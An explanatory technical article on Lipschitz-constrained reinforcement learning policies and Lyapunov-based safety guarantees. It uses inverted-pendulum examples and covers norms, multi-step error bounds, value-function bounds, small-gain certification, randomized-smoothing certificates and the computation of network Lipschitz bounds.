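# Lipschitz-constrained policies and Lyapunov-based safe reinforcement learning

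## What is a Lipschitz bound on a policy, and what does safety mean here?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect reward or avoid cost. It learns a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps the state of a system to an action. A Lipschitz-constrained policy is trained under a limit on how much its action may change when its input changes by a given amount. This condition is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who wrote down an early form of it in 1864. Lyapunov-based safe reinforcement learning uses a function of the state that decreases at every step, which proves that the system settles where its designer wants it.

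Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) point out in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* that learning algorithms rarely run on physical machines outside universities, because the policies they try while learning may break the machine or harm its surroundings. In many trained neural networks, a change to the input too small for a person to notice can also alter the output completely. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, present a known Lipschitz constant as the way to rule this out that takes the least computation.

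### An inverted pendulum

Take a rod with a weight at its upper end and a motor at the hinge below. The motor has to keep the rod upright. The state x consists of the angle ψ from the vertical and the angular velocity ω, and the action u is the motor's torque. Berkenkamp and colleagues use this system as their test case, with the equation of motion

m l² ψ̈ = m g l sin ψ − λ ψ̇ + u,

where m is the mass, l the length, g the gravitational acceleration and λ the friction. A computer reads the state and sets the torque at regular intervals, so it is convenient to work in steps: x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t). The function f is the dynamics. Once the policy π chooses the torque, the system becomes x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t)), and this is the closed loop. Stability and safety are properties of the closed loop. Nobody can read them off the policy alone.

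The motor's torque limit restricts the states from which any policy can recover. Gravity pulls the leaning rod over with a torque of mgl sin ψ. If the motor can supply at most half of mgl, it cannot raise the rod from rest once the lean passes 30 degrees, since sin 30° is one half, and the rod falls under any policy.

### The Lipschitz constant

A policy has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

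‖π(x) − π(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all states x and x′.

The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. Suppose the policy is u = −(3ψ + 4ω), and a faulty sensor reports both the angle and the velocity 0.01 too high. The torque is then off by 0.07. In the Euclidean (ℓ2) norm, the policy's constant is √(3² + 4²) = 5 and the sensor error has size 0.0141, so the inequality allows a torque error of up to 0.0707. In the ℓ∞ norm, which takes the largest single error, the constant is 3 + 4 = 7 and the limit is exactly 0.07. In the ℓ1 norm, which adds the errors up, the constant is 4 and the limit is 0.08. A constant therefore has no definite meaning unless its norm is stated. It also depends on the units, since measuring the angle in degrees would shrink the coefficient 3 to about 0.05.

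The choice of norm hardly changes the result with two state variables, but it matters a lot with images. If every pixel of an 84-by-84 image shifts by ε, the ℓ∞ size of the change is ε but its ℓ2 size is 84ε, so an ℓ2 bound gives only a weak guarantee against that kind of error. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) instead uses the ℓ∞ norm to bound its policy networks, while Berkenkamp and colleagues use the ℓ1 norm, so Lipschitz constants from different papers are often not comparable.

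The inequality above is global, meaning it covers every pair of states. A local constant covers only pairs within some region. If the motor limits the example policy's torque to ±1, the policy still has slope 5 near the upright position, but where the motor is at its limit the torque doesn't change, so the local constant there is 0. The global constant is still 5 because it has to cover the steepest region. A local constant can therefore give a much tighter bound around a particular state, but the bound holds only while the true and measured states stay inside the region. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025), which studies policies that learn by imitating demonstrations, relates a policy's robustness at each state to a local constant but constrains the global constant in training.

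For a smooth policy, the Lipschitz constant over a convex region is the largest norm of the Jacobian in that region. The Jacobian is the matrix of the policy's partial derivatives, here (−3, −4), and its norm is the steepest rate of change at one state. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, have kinks where no derivative exists. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, proved that the same rule holds for these networks if, at each kink, one uses the Jacobians found just around it and their averages. They also warn that standard software can return the wrong slope. For example, the function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch returns a slope of 2 at zero. Almost all ReLU networks do not have this problem.

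A policy that applies full torque to the left on one side of a line in its input space and full torque to the right on the other has no Lipschitz constant, because its output jumps from −1 to +1 over zero distance. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) trained a pendulum policy without a Lipschitz bound and found something close to this, with sharp boundaries where the torque changes sign. Under a bound of 4, the policy's input must change by at least 0.5 for its output to go from −1 to +1.

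### Proven bounds and estimates

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard and takes too long for networks of realistic size. There are two substitutes, one that overestimates the constant and one that underestimates it.

A Lipschitz bound is a proven upper limit. The easiest one to obtain is the product of the constants of the network's layers, which Brau and colleagues describe as typically far too high. An estimate comes from a search. Barbara and colleagues look for the state x and the small change v that make the ratio

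‖π(x + v) − π(x)‖ / ‖v‖

as large as possible, and report the largest value they find. Since the true constant is at least as large as any ratio that actually occurs, the result is a lower limit. It can be badly wrong in the dangerous direction. If a policy is flat nearly everywhere and very steep in one narrow band, a search that misses the band returns a figure near zero.

An estimate of the Lipschitz constant can refute a claimed bound, and the gap between the two shows how much slack the bound contains. But the estimate cannot replace the bound in a proof, because the search that produced it may have missed a larger value.

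### Random actions and discrete choices

For a deterministic policy the bound speaks directly about the action: an input error of size ε moves the action by at most Lε. Many algorithms train random policies instead, so that the program tries out a variety of actions. In a Gaussian policy, the network outputs a mean and the algorithm adds noise, often with a covariance Σ that does not depend on the state. The bound then applies to the mean. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, translate it into a statement about the whole distribution of actions. They use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions can give to the same event, and show that it is at most

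Lε / √(2π λ_min(Σ)),

with λ_min(Σ) the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance. For a single torque with L = 5, ε = 0.01 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, this comes to about 0.2. With noise of 0.01 it comes to about 2, which is no information, because the distance never exceeds 1. The less noise the policy has, the less a bound on its mean reveals about total variation, although the mean itself still moves by no more than 0.05.

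When the policy chooses from a short list of actions, such as "up", "down" and "stay", the network gives each action a score. One common method turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function and samples an action from them. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/2 in every ℓp norm, so the probabilities move at most half as far as the scores.

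The other method picks the action with the highest score. That choice cannot be Lipschitz, since it jumps from one action to another where the top two scores are equal. A Lipschitz bound on the scores instead gives a radius around the input within which the action does not change. If the scores have Lipschitz constant L in the ℓ2 norm, and the best score leads the runner-up by a margin M, Brau and colleagues show that no input change smaller than M / (√2 L) can alter the choice. A margin of 1.4 and a constant of 10 give a radius of about 0.1. The radius shrinks to zero as the top two scores approach a tie, however small L is. The result certifies only that the action stays the same within the radius, even if that action is wrong.

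### Wrong observations, disturbances and safety

Papers on this subject promise "robustness" or "safety" and mean at least three different things.

One aim is robustness to wrong observations. The rod's true state is x_t, but the policy receives x_t + v_t, so the next state is f(x_t, π(x_t + v_t)). *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from an inaccurate GPS position and drives into a wall. A Lipschitz bound L on the policy limits the resulting error in the action to at most L‖v_t‖, and the proof requires no knowledge of the dynamics of the car or the rod.

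Robustness to disturbances concerns real changes in the state. If a gust tilts the rod slightly and the sensor reports the new angle correctly, the policy should react, and limiting its reaction may do harm. For example, a policy that never applies torque has a Lipschitz constant of 0. Sensor errors cannot affect it, but the slightest disturbance makes the rod fall. Near the upright position, gravity's torque grows as mglψ, and the motor's torque must grow faster than that to bring the rod back. A policy whose Lipschitz constant is below mgl (in torque per radian) therefore cannot hold the rod up.

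Papers use "robust" for both wrong observations and changed dynamics. *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations* (2021) limits a policy's Lipschitz constant to make it robust to "disturbances". Its robustness measure deals with perturbations of the feedback signal, which are wrong observations in the sense used above. Others call a policy robust if it copes with a change in the dynamics, such as a heavier weight on the rod. Zhang and colleagues distinguish that case from their own, because the policy sees the true state but the system responds differently.

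Berkenkamp and colleagues define safety in terms of a region of attraction, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside and within which it converges to the goal. A system fails if it leaves that set. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022), a survey of methods that learn safety proofs with neural networks, uses a weaker definition, under which a system is safe if it never enters a given set of forbidden states. Under either definition, safety and robustness do not always go together. A policy that always applies full torque in one direction or the other may recover the rod from a wide range of positions, but a tiny sensor error near the switching line reverses the motor. A gentle policy may tolerate every sensor error but be able to recover only from the slightest lean.

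### Lyapunov functions and barrier functions

A Lyapunov function v works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and it satisfies the decrease condition

v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x)

at every state other than the goal in the region of interest. A level set V(c) = {x : v(x) ≤ c} contains all states with at most a given energy. Berkenkamp and colleagues take over a standard theorem: if the dynamics are Lipschitz and the decrease condition holds throughout V(c), then V(c) is a region of attraction. In symbols, x_0 ∈ V(c) implies that x_t ∈ V(c) for all t and that x_t → 0. The energy can never climb back to c, so the state cannot get out. A question about the whole future thus becomes a question about single steps.

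A simplified version of the pendulum illustrates the theorem. Let x be the lean alone, let it grow by a fifth at each step if nobody acts, and let the action be at most 1 in either direction: x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t. Take the policy u = −0.5x, cut off at ±1, and v(x) = x². While |x| is at most 2, each step multiplies x by 0.7 and v by 0.49. Between 2 and 5, the motor is at its limit and |x| becomes 1.2|x| − 1, which is smaller than |x|. At 5 the lean stays the same, and beyond 5 it grows. Every level set with c below 25 is therefore a region of attraction.

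A smaller Lipschitz constant does not always make a policy safer. In the toy pendulum, the policy −0.1x lets the lean x grow by a tenth each step without bound, while −3x overshoots and x never settles. A policy −kx, whose Lipschitz constant is k, brings the pendulum to rest only if k is between 0.2 and 2.2.

A barrier function h proves less and asks for less. It marks out a set of permitted states, those with h(x) ≤ 0, and in the continuous-time form that Dawson and colleagues give it must satisfy

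dh/dt ≤ −α(h(x)),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the edge of the set h is zero, so h cannot rise there and the state cannot cross. (Some authors reverse the sign of h.) The rod may rock to and fro inside the set for ever. Finding such a set takes some care: "less than 30 degrees from the vertical" will not do for the pendulum, because a rod at 29 degrees that is swinging outwards fast will cross the line whatever the motor does. Every Lyapunov function supplies barrier functions for free, since h = v − c keeps the state inside V(c).

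### Why the argument needs both

Berkenkamp and colleagues require both the dynamics and the policy to be Lipschitz, with constants L_f and L_π in the ℓ1 norm. The closed loop then has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_f(1 + L_π). In the toy example, L_f is 1.2 and L_π is 0.5, which gives 1.8. The policy u = +0.5x has the same bound, even though it pushes the rod over instead of back, because the bound limits the size of each reaction but not its direction. A Lyapunov function is used to show that the reactions stabilize the system over time. The Lipschitz bound makes it possible to prove the Lyapunov function's decrease condition when a computer can check it at only finitely many states.

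A designer can choose L_π and build a network that satisfies that bound. But L_f depends on the rod, the motor and the friction in the hinge, and the designer has to assume a value for it.

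## What does the bound guarantee when the policy acts step after step?

If observation errors are at most ε, the error in the action is at most L_π ε at every step, under any dynamics. But the first wrong action changes the next state, so from the second step on, the policy receives a wrong observation of a state that already differs from the one it would have reached without errors. Barbara and colleagues note that finding the error that distorts a single action most amounts to computing a local Lipschitz constant. Finding the sequence of errors that reduces the reward most is harder, because the attacker must also know how each wrong action propagates through the dynamics.

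### Choices from a list

As the previous section noted, a policy that picks the action with the highest score keeps the same choice within a radius of M / (√2 L), where M is the lead of the best score and L is the ℓ2 constant of the scores. The factor √2 comes from comparing two scores. If an observation error of size ε changes the vector of scores by Δ, the lead of action a over action b changes by Δ_a − Δ_b, which is at most √2 ‖Δ‖ in the ℓ2 norm, with equality when one score falls exactly as far as the other rises and the rest stay fixed. Since ‖Δ‖ is at most Lε, the lead shrinks by at most √2 Lε. If L is the ℓ∞ constant instead, each of the two scores can move by the full Lε, so the radius is M / (2L).

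If the dynamics are deterministic and the error stays below the radius at every state the system visits, the policy takes the same actions it would have taken without errors, so the trajectory does not change. The guarantee ends at the first state where the margin is too small for the error. A single changed action there can send the system to a very different state, and the Lipschitz bound on the scores does not limit how far the trajectory deviates.

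### Errors over many steps

With continuous actions, every error moves the action a little, and the deviations can build up. Take two copies of the closed loop that start in the same state. One policy receives correct observations, while the other receives observations that are off by up to ε. Let δ(t) be the distance between the two states after t steps. The inputs to the two policies differ by at most δ(t) + ε, so their actions differ by at most L_π(δ(t) + ε). If the dynamics have constant L_f for state and action together, in the ℓ1 norm, then

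δ(t+1) ≤ L_f(1 + L_π) δ(t) + L_f L_π ε.

Write a for L_f(1 + L_π). Starting from δ(0) = 0 and applying the inequality T times gives

δ(T) ≤ L_f L_π ε · (a^T − 1) / (a − 1)

whenever a is not 1. If a is below 1, the deviation never exceeds L_f L_π ε / (1 − a), however long the system runs. If a is above 1, the limit grows exponentially.

After ten steps, the bound is about 700 times too high for the simplified pendulum from the previous section, x_{t+1} = 1.2x_t + u_t, with policy u = −0.7x and observation errors of up to 0.01. Here a is 1.2 × 1.7 = 2.04, so the formula allows a deviation of about 10. The actual closed loop is x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t − 0.7v_t, where v_t is the observation error. It halves any existing deviation at each step and adds at most 0.007, so the worst possible deviation is 0.014.

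Part of the excess comes from using one constant for both state and action. The next state changes by 1.2 per unit of state but only by 1 per unit of action, and using separate constants lowers a to 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9 and the ten-step limit to about 4.8. The rest arises because a Lipschitz constant measures the size of the policy's reaction but not its direction. Here the reaction opposes the deviation, so the true factor is 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. The policy u = +0.7x has the same constant, and under it the deviation can reach 4.8, so these constants alone cannot give a tighter limit. A Lyapunov function takes the direction of the reaction into account and can give a much tighter one.

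### Why a smaller constant can be less robust

Now vary the gain k in u = −kx. Within the stable range, from 0.2 to 2.2, the largest deviation that persistent errors of size ε can sustain is

kε / (1 − |1.2 − k|).

For ε = 0.01, this gives the following deviations from the goal:

| Gain k | Lipschitz limit after 10 steps | True worst case after 10 steps | Lasting worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.020 | 0.030 (3ε) |
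| 0.7 | 10 | 0.014 | 0.014 (1.4ε) |
| 1.2 | 144 | 0.012 | 0.012 (1.2ε) |
| 2.0 | about 3,400 | 0.089 | 0.100 (10ε) |

The smallest gain is best by the Lipschitz limit, but the true worst case is lowest at k = 1.2. At that gain the policy cancels the whole deviation in one step, so each state depends only on the latest error. A gain of 0.3 makes each action less sensitive to errors, but the system keeps nine tenths of its old deviation at every step, so the effect of a constant sensor bias accumulates. At 2.0 the policy overshoots, and errors that alternate in sign make the swings larger. Barbara and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained pendulum policies, where the tightest bound they tried made performance worse.

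The best gain also depends on the kind of error. If the errors are independent random noise with standard deviation σ, the state eventually fluctuates with standard deviation kσ / √(1 − (1.2 − k)²). This is 0.69σ at k = 0.3 and 1.2σ at k = 1.2, with a minimum near k = 0.37. A fairly low gain is therefore better for random noise, while a higher gain is better for a consistent sensor error.

In both cases, the effect of an error depends on how fast the closed loop forgets it. Pfrommer, Simchowitz and Jadbabaie (2025), in *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability*, work with a property that describes this for nonlinear systems. They compare an undisturbed trajectory x_t with a trajectory x′_t whose actions are off by d_t, and require

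‖x′_t − x_t‖ ≤ κ(‖x′_0 − x_0‖, t) + ρ(max_{k<t} ‖d_k‖)

at every time t. The first term fades with time, and the second grows from zero with the largest action error so far. This is incremental input-to-state stability. If a policy has a Lipschitz bound, an observation error of ε produces an action error of at most L_π ε, so a system with this property never deviates by more than ρ(L_π ε) from the trajectory it would have followed. In the scalar example, ρ(s) is s / (1 − |1.2 − k|), which gives back the formula for the lasting error.

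Incremental stability requires more than convergence to a goal. Pfrommer and colleagues describe a system in the plane that shrinks every state towards the origin but rotates it clockwise on one side of a line and anticlockwise on the other. Every trajectory ends at the origin, but two that start close together on opposite sides of the line can separate on the way. That separation may be dangerous for a robot that has to pass between obstacles.

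### Bounds on the total reward

Researchers usually evaluate a reinforcement learning policy by its return, the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t for a discount factor γ below 1. The value function gives the expected return from each starting state. If this function is Lipschitz, nearby states have similar expected returns.

The usual sufficient condition, which appears in work by Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010) and by Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta (2015), is γL_f(1 + L_π) < 1. *Stepsize Learning for Policy Gradient Methods in Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the resulting constant of the value function as

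L_r(1 + L_π) / (1 − γL_f(1 + L_π)),

where L_r is the Lipschitz constant of the reward in state and action. The formula adds up a geometric series. Two starting states at distance d are at most (L_f(1 + L_π))^t d apart after t steps, so their rewards at that point differ by at most L_r(1 + L_π) times as much, and the discount shrinks each later term. When the next state is random, L_f instead limits the Wasserstein distance between distributions of next states, which is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

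The condition is very restrictive. In the example with k = 0.7 it requires 2.04γ < 1, so γ must be below 0.49, which discounts a reward ten steps ahead to less than a thousandth of its size. With the common choice γ = 0.99, L_f = 1.2 violates the condition even if the policy's action never changes with the state. Many physical systems have L_f of about 1 or more, because the next state is nearly equal to the present one over a short time step. With L_f = 1 and γ = 0.99, the policy constant must be below about 0.01.

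*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves a sharper version with one constant for the state, L_x, and one for the action, L_u:

γ(L_x + L_π L_u) < 1.

This helps when a single action moves the state only slightly. If L_x is 1 and L_u is 0.01, the policy's constant may be as large as 1 instead of 0.01. It does not help the pendulum example at γ = 0.99, since L_x alone is 1.2. *DeepMDP* (2019) gives a condition that does cover this example, requiring the closed loop as a whole to have a Lipschitz constant below 1/γ. For k = 0.7 that constant is 0.5, which satisfies the condition for every discount factor. With the reward −|x| and γ = 0.99, the value function is −1.98|x|, and its slope matches the *DeepMDP* formula exactly. Using this condition, however, requires a bound on the policy and the dynamics together.

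*Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) shows that a better proof could not loosen the original condition in general. Its proof uses a system with only one available action, so the policy's Lipschitz constant is 0, and the slope of the value function at one point equals the formula's constant. The paper also shows that when the condition fails, the value function may not be Lipschitz, even if the dynamics, reward and policy all are.

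The uncontrolled pendulum illustrates this failure. Suppose that x grows by a fifth at each step, the cost per step is |x| up to a maximum of 1, and γ = 0.99. The total cost is zero if the pendulum starts at the goal. If it starts 0.001 away, the total is about 72 out of a possible 100, because the rod reaches the maximum cost per step after 38 steps and stays there. If it starts 0.000001 away, the total is still about 49. The ratio of total cost to starting distance has no upper limit, so the value function has no Lipschitz constant.

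Pfrommer and colleagues prove the converse, that smooth value functions can imply stable dynamics. One value function is not enough, since a reward that depends only on the rod's angle is unaffected by a deviation in its velocity. They therefore consider a family of rewards that together distinguish any two states, for example one reward for each coordinate of the state. For a Lipschitz policy, incremental stability with a given decay rate is equivalent to uniform Hölder continuity of the value functions of all these rewards. (Hölder continuity generalizes Lipschitz continuity by allowing a power of the distance in place of the distance itself.) None of these value functions has to be a Lyapunov function. The theorem is hard to use as a practical test because the condition must hold for a range of discount schedules, with constants that match the decay rate.

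A Lipschitz value function also limits how much observation errors can reduce the return. In the example with k = 0.7, an error of 0.01 changes the action, and therefore the next state, by at most 0.007. This lowers the next state's value by at most 1.98 × 0.007, and the discounted sum of these losses over all steps is at most 1.37. A constant sensor error of 0.01 causes exactly that total loss when the rod starts at the goal.

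Zhang and colleagues bound the loss without assuming that the dynamics or rewards are smooth. If no reward exceeds R_max in size, an attacker who alters the observations can lower the return from any state by at most

2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] R_max · D,

where D is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action distributions at a true state and at any observation the attacker may substitute for it. For γ = 0.99, the factor in front of D is about 19,800 R_max. But with such rewards two returns can never differ by more than 200 R_max, so the theorem has content only if D is below about 0.01. It says nothing useful about deterministic policies, for which D is 1 as soon as any action changes.

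Pedley and colleagues combine this result with a Lipschitz bound to show that the loss is at most a constant times Lε, and they acknowledge that the bound can be loose. For the Gaussian policy of the previous section, with L = 5 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, D falls below 0.01 only when the observation error is below about 0.0005. For softmax policies, Pedley and colleagues multiply the network's ℓ2 bound by 1/4. That factor follows from Nair's theorem if the scores are measured in the ℓ1 norm, but in the ℓ2 norm it must be at least 1/(2√2), or about 0.35, to cover the case of two equally likely actions.

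Zhang and colleagues also show that robustness to such attacks can conflict with performance. In an environment with three states, an attacker who swaps the observations reduces the return of the policy that is optimal without an attack to zero. The attack doesn't affect a policy that picks actions at random regardless of the state, so that policy earns a higher return. In some environments, no policy is best from every starting state under attack.

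### Small gain and limits on the policy's gradients

Control theorists often study feedback by asking how much a signal grows on its way round the loop. Suppose a system turns a sequence of actions u into a sequence of states x, and the size of x is at most G times the size of u. Here the size of a signal is the square root of its total energy, which is its squared magnitude summed over time, and the smallest such G is the L2 gain. A policy with Lipschitz constant L_π that outputs zero at the goal multiplies the size of a signal by at most L_π. If the learning program adds exploration noise e to the policy's actions, then

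‖u‖ ≤ ‖e‖ + L_π G ‖u‖,

and if L_π G is below 1, the size of u is at most ‖e‖ / (1 − L_π G). The noise cannot build up, because every trip round the loop weakens it. This is the small-gain argument.

The small-gain argument does not apply to the uncontrolled pendulum, which falls over without any input and so has no finite gain. A designer can first install a fixed controller, say −0.7x, and let the learned policy add a further action w. The system becomes x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + w_t, whose gain is 2, and the small-gain argument permits any learned policy with a constant below 0.5. This limit is still much too strict. It excludes w = −0.6x, which brings the rod back faster than the fixed controller alone, because that policy has the same constant as w = +0.6x, which makes the rod fall. The correct requirement in this example is that the slope of w stay between −1.5 and 0.5.

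Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, derive two-sided limits of this kind for systems with many states and actions. They write the dynamics in continuous time as

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + g_t(x),

with a linear part that settles by itself and a remainder g_t that may be nonlinear, may change over time and need not be known exactly. For every action i and every observed variable j, they set a lower and an upper limit on the policy's partial derivative ∂π_i/∂x_j. These limits contain more information than a single Lipschitz constant. One of their examples is a function with two outputs whose overall constant is 1, although the first output depends only on the first input, with a slope between −0.1 and 0.6.

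The proof turns each limit into an inequality between the policy's inputs and outputs. Between any two observations, the change in action i is a sum of terms, one for each variable, and each term equals the change in that variable times a slope within the allowed limits. This gives one quadratic inequality per term. A computer then searches for an energy-like function xᵀPx, and for non-negative weights on the inequalities, such that

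d(xᵀPx)/dt < G‖e‖² − ‖x‖²/G.

Once G is fixed, the search is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that standard software solves efficiently, so Jin and Lavaei start with a small G and raise it until a solution exists. Summing the inequality over time shows that if the system starts from rest, the total energy of the state is at most G² times that of the noise. The method does not need the network's weights, so the guarantee holds even as training changes them, provided the derivatives stay within their limits.

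For linear systems, Jin and Lavaei also examine how much stricter the test is than necessary. They treat the terms for the separate variables as if each could vary independently, which allows more policies than can occur. If the system is stable for every policy in this larger class, the program will always find a proof, so any unnecessary strictness comes from enlarging the class.

They tested the method in simulations of aircraft flying in formation and of frequency control in a power grid, and report that the learned policies performed well while staying within the certified limits. The aircraft model is unstable on its own, so a simple feedback rule stabilizes it first and the learned policy adds to that rule's output, as in the pendulum example.

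The guarantee bounds energy over time but allows a short, high peak, so it does not by itself keep the state out of a forbidden region. The designer chooses the derivative limits, but whether they ensure stability depends on A, B and the assumed limits on g_t, which describe the physical system and may be wrong.

### Certified lower bounds on the return

Another group of methods needs no constant for the dynamics. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each observation before the policy sees it. An observation error δ then merely shifts the centre of the noise, and the total variation distance between the original and the shifted distribution is

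2Φ(‖δ‖ / 2σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This is at most ‖δ‖ / (σ√(2π)), so the distribution of actions changes gradually with the observation even if the underlying policy jumps. The designer obtains a Lipschitz property without having to constrain the network.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes how this idea developed. Kumar and colleagues (2021) used it to prove lower bounds on the total reward under attack. CROP, a method by Wu and colleagues (2022), averages each action's predicted return over the noise, then uses the gap between the two highest averages to compute a radius within which the action cannot change. Where an attack could exceed that radius, CROP follows the possible alternative actions and takes the lowest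 total reward it finds. Mu and colleagues (2024) reformulated the search for the worst return as a convex optimization problem, which Li and colleagues extend.

Their paper replaces the expected return with a measure that penalizes variation. For a return R and a risk parameter β below zero, it is

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

which for small β is close to the mean plus β/2 times the variance. The attacker has a fixed budget for the whole episode. Li and colleagues consider every distribution of trajectories within a certain statistical distance of the unattacked one, a set large enough to include all those the attacker can cause. The worst case over this set reduces to a problem with two unknowns. They estimate it by running the noisy policy many times without an attack, and allow for sampling error so that the final lower bound holds with 99 per cent confidence.

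The distance calculation assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation. This assumption comes from the earlier work, where Kumar and colleagues proved that the worst attacker can be represented as using the whole budget at the first step.

Li and colleagues tested policies on a simulated lunar lander, a cart that balances a pole and a problem of when to repair a machine. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified returns than policies trained for the average return, especially under large attack budgets. On the lunar lander, the bounds rose as training became more risk-averse, with the training parameter going from −0.3 to −0.7, but fell at −0.8. The machine problem suggests why risk-averse training can help. Its optimal policy orders a repair once wear passes a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold, so a misread wear level is less likely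 to delay a repair. The policy still switches abruptly between its two actions, so its added robustness comes from the lower threshold and not from a smaller Lipschitz constant.

These certificates bound the return of the policy with the added noise, so a policy with a high certified return may still occasionally enter a forbidden state. The ℓ2 budget covers the total error across all steps, so a sensor that is off by 0.01 at each of 400 steps uses up a budget of 0.2. With the noise level of 0.05 from the lunar lander tests, an error of 0.2 in the first observation gives a total variation distance of about 0.95, so the certificate guarantees very little.

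## How is the bound imposed on a neural network?

The certificates just described add noise to the observations and leave the network unchanged. The alternative is to constrain the network itself, so that the designer knows L_π before the policy acts. This requires an upper bound that is quick to compute, because training changes the weights thousands of times.

### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

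A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units computes f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b), where σ applies ReLU to each entry. At each input, every hidden unit is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. The Jacobian is W₂JW₁, where J is the diagonal matrix of these slopes, and the Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of the Jacobian over all on/off patterns that occur. A layer of 64 units allows up to 2⁶⁴ patterns, or about 18 billion billion.

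*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Virmaux and Scaman, 2018) proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. Jordan and Dimakis showed that for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, even approximating the constant to within a very large factor is NP-hard. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), newer results imply that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the constant of a three-layer network to within any factor, unless P = NP. The same paper proves that for two layers, exact computation is NP-hard in every ℓp norm, and that under a standard conjecture the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

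These theorems concern the hardest networks of each size. For small networks with a single output, Jordan and Dimakis were able to compute the exact local Lipschitz constant in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. They used a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Here, those unknowns are the on-off states of the units. This calculation can check a finished policy, but it is too slow to repeat at every training step.

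### The product of the layers

The usual upper bound follows the difference between two inputs through the network. The matrix W₁ stretches it by at most its spectral norm ‖W₁‖, which is the largest singular value of the matrix. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, and W₂ stretches the result by at most ‖W₂‖. Therefore

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ ‖x − x′‖,

and for a deeper network the bound is the product of all the layers' spectral norms.

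This bound can be far too high. Let W₁ be the diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 0.1, and let W₂ = (0.1, 10), with no biases. Both norms are about 10, so the product is about 100. But the network computes

0.1 ReLU(10x₁) + 10 ReLU(0.1x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂),

whose steepest gradient is (1, 1), so the true constant is √2. The bound is 70 times too high because the input that the first layer amplifies is the one that the second layer suppresses. If one writes the same function with W₁ = I and W₂ = (1, 1), the product is exactly √2. The product bound thus depends on how the weights are divided between the layers, even when the function stays the same.

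Rescaling a network's units does not always close the gap between the product of its layer norms and its true Lipschitz constant. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which computes |x|, has weights W₁ = (1, −1)ᵀ and W₂ = (1, 1), each with norm √2. The product of the norms is 2 but the true constant is 1, and no rescaling of the two units brings the product below 2.

### A tighter bound from a semidefinite program

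Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, get closer to the true constant by using more information about the activation function. Compare two inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δz = W₁Δx be the resulting difference at the entrance to the hidden units, and Δh the difference at their exit. The product bound uses only the fact that Δh_i is no larger than Δz_i. But ReLU also never decreases, so Δh_i has the same sign as Δz_i or is zero. Both facts together say that

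Δh_i (Δz_i − Δh_i) ≥ 0

for every unit i. The method then looks for non-negative weights λ_i such that

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖W₂Δh‖² ≥ 2 Σ λ_i Δh_i (Δz_i − Δh_i)

for all Δx and Δh. The right-hand side is never negative for differences that the network can produce, so neither is the left-hand side, and L is a Lipschitz bound.

For |x|, setting L = 1 and both weights to 1 makes the left-hand side minus the right-hand side equal to (Δx − Δh₁ + Δh₂)². This cannot be negative, so the method proves the exact constant of 1. It also gives exactly √2 for the example where the product was about 100.

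Finding the smallest L is a semidefinite program, the type of problem that Jin and Lavaei solve for their derivative limits. The result is only an upper bound, because the inequalities let each unit have any slope between 0 and 1 regardless of the others. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, and its two units are never active at the same time. The program allows both to have slope 1 at once, so it returns 2 instead of 1.

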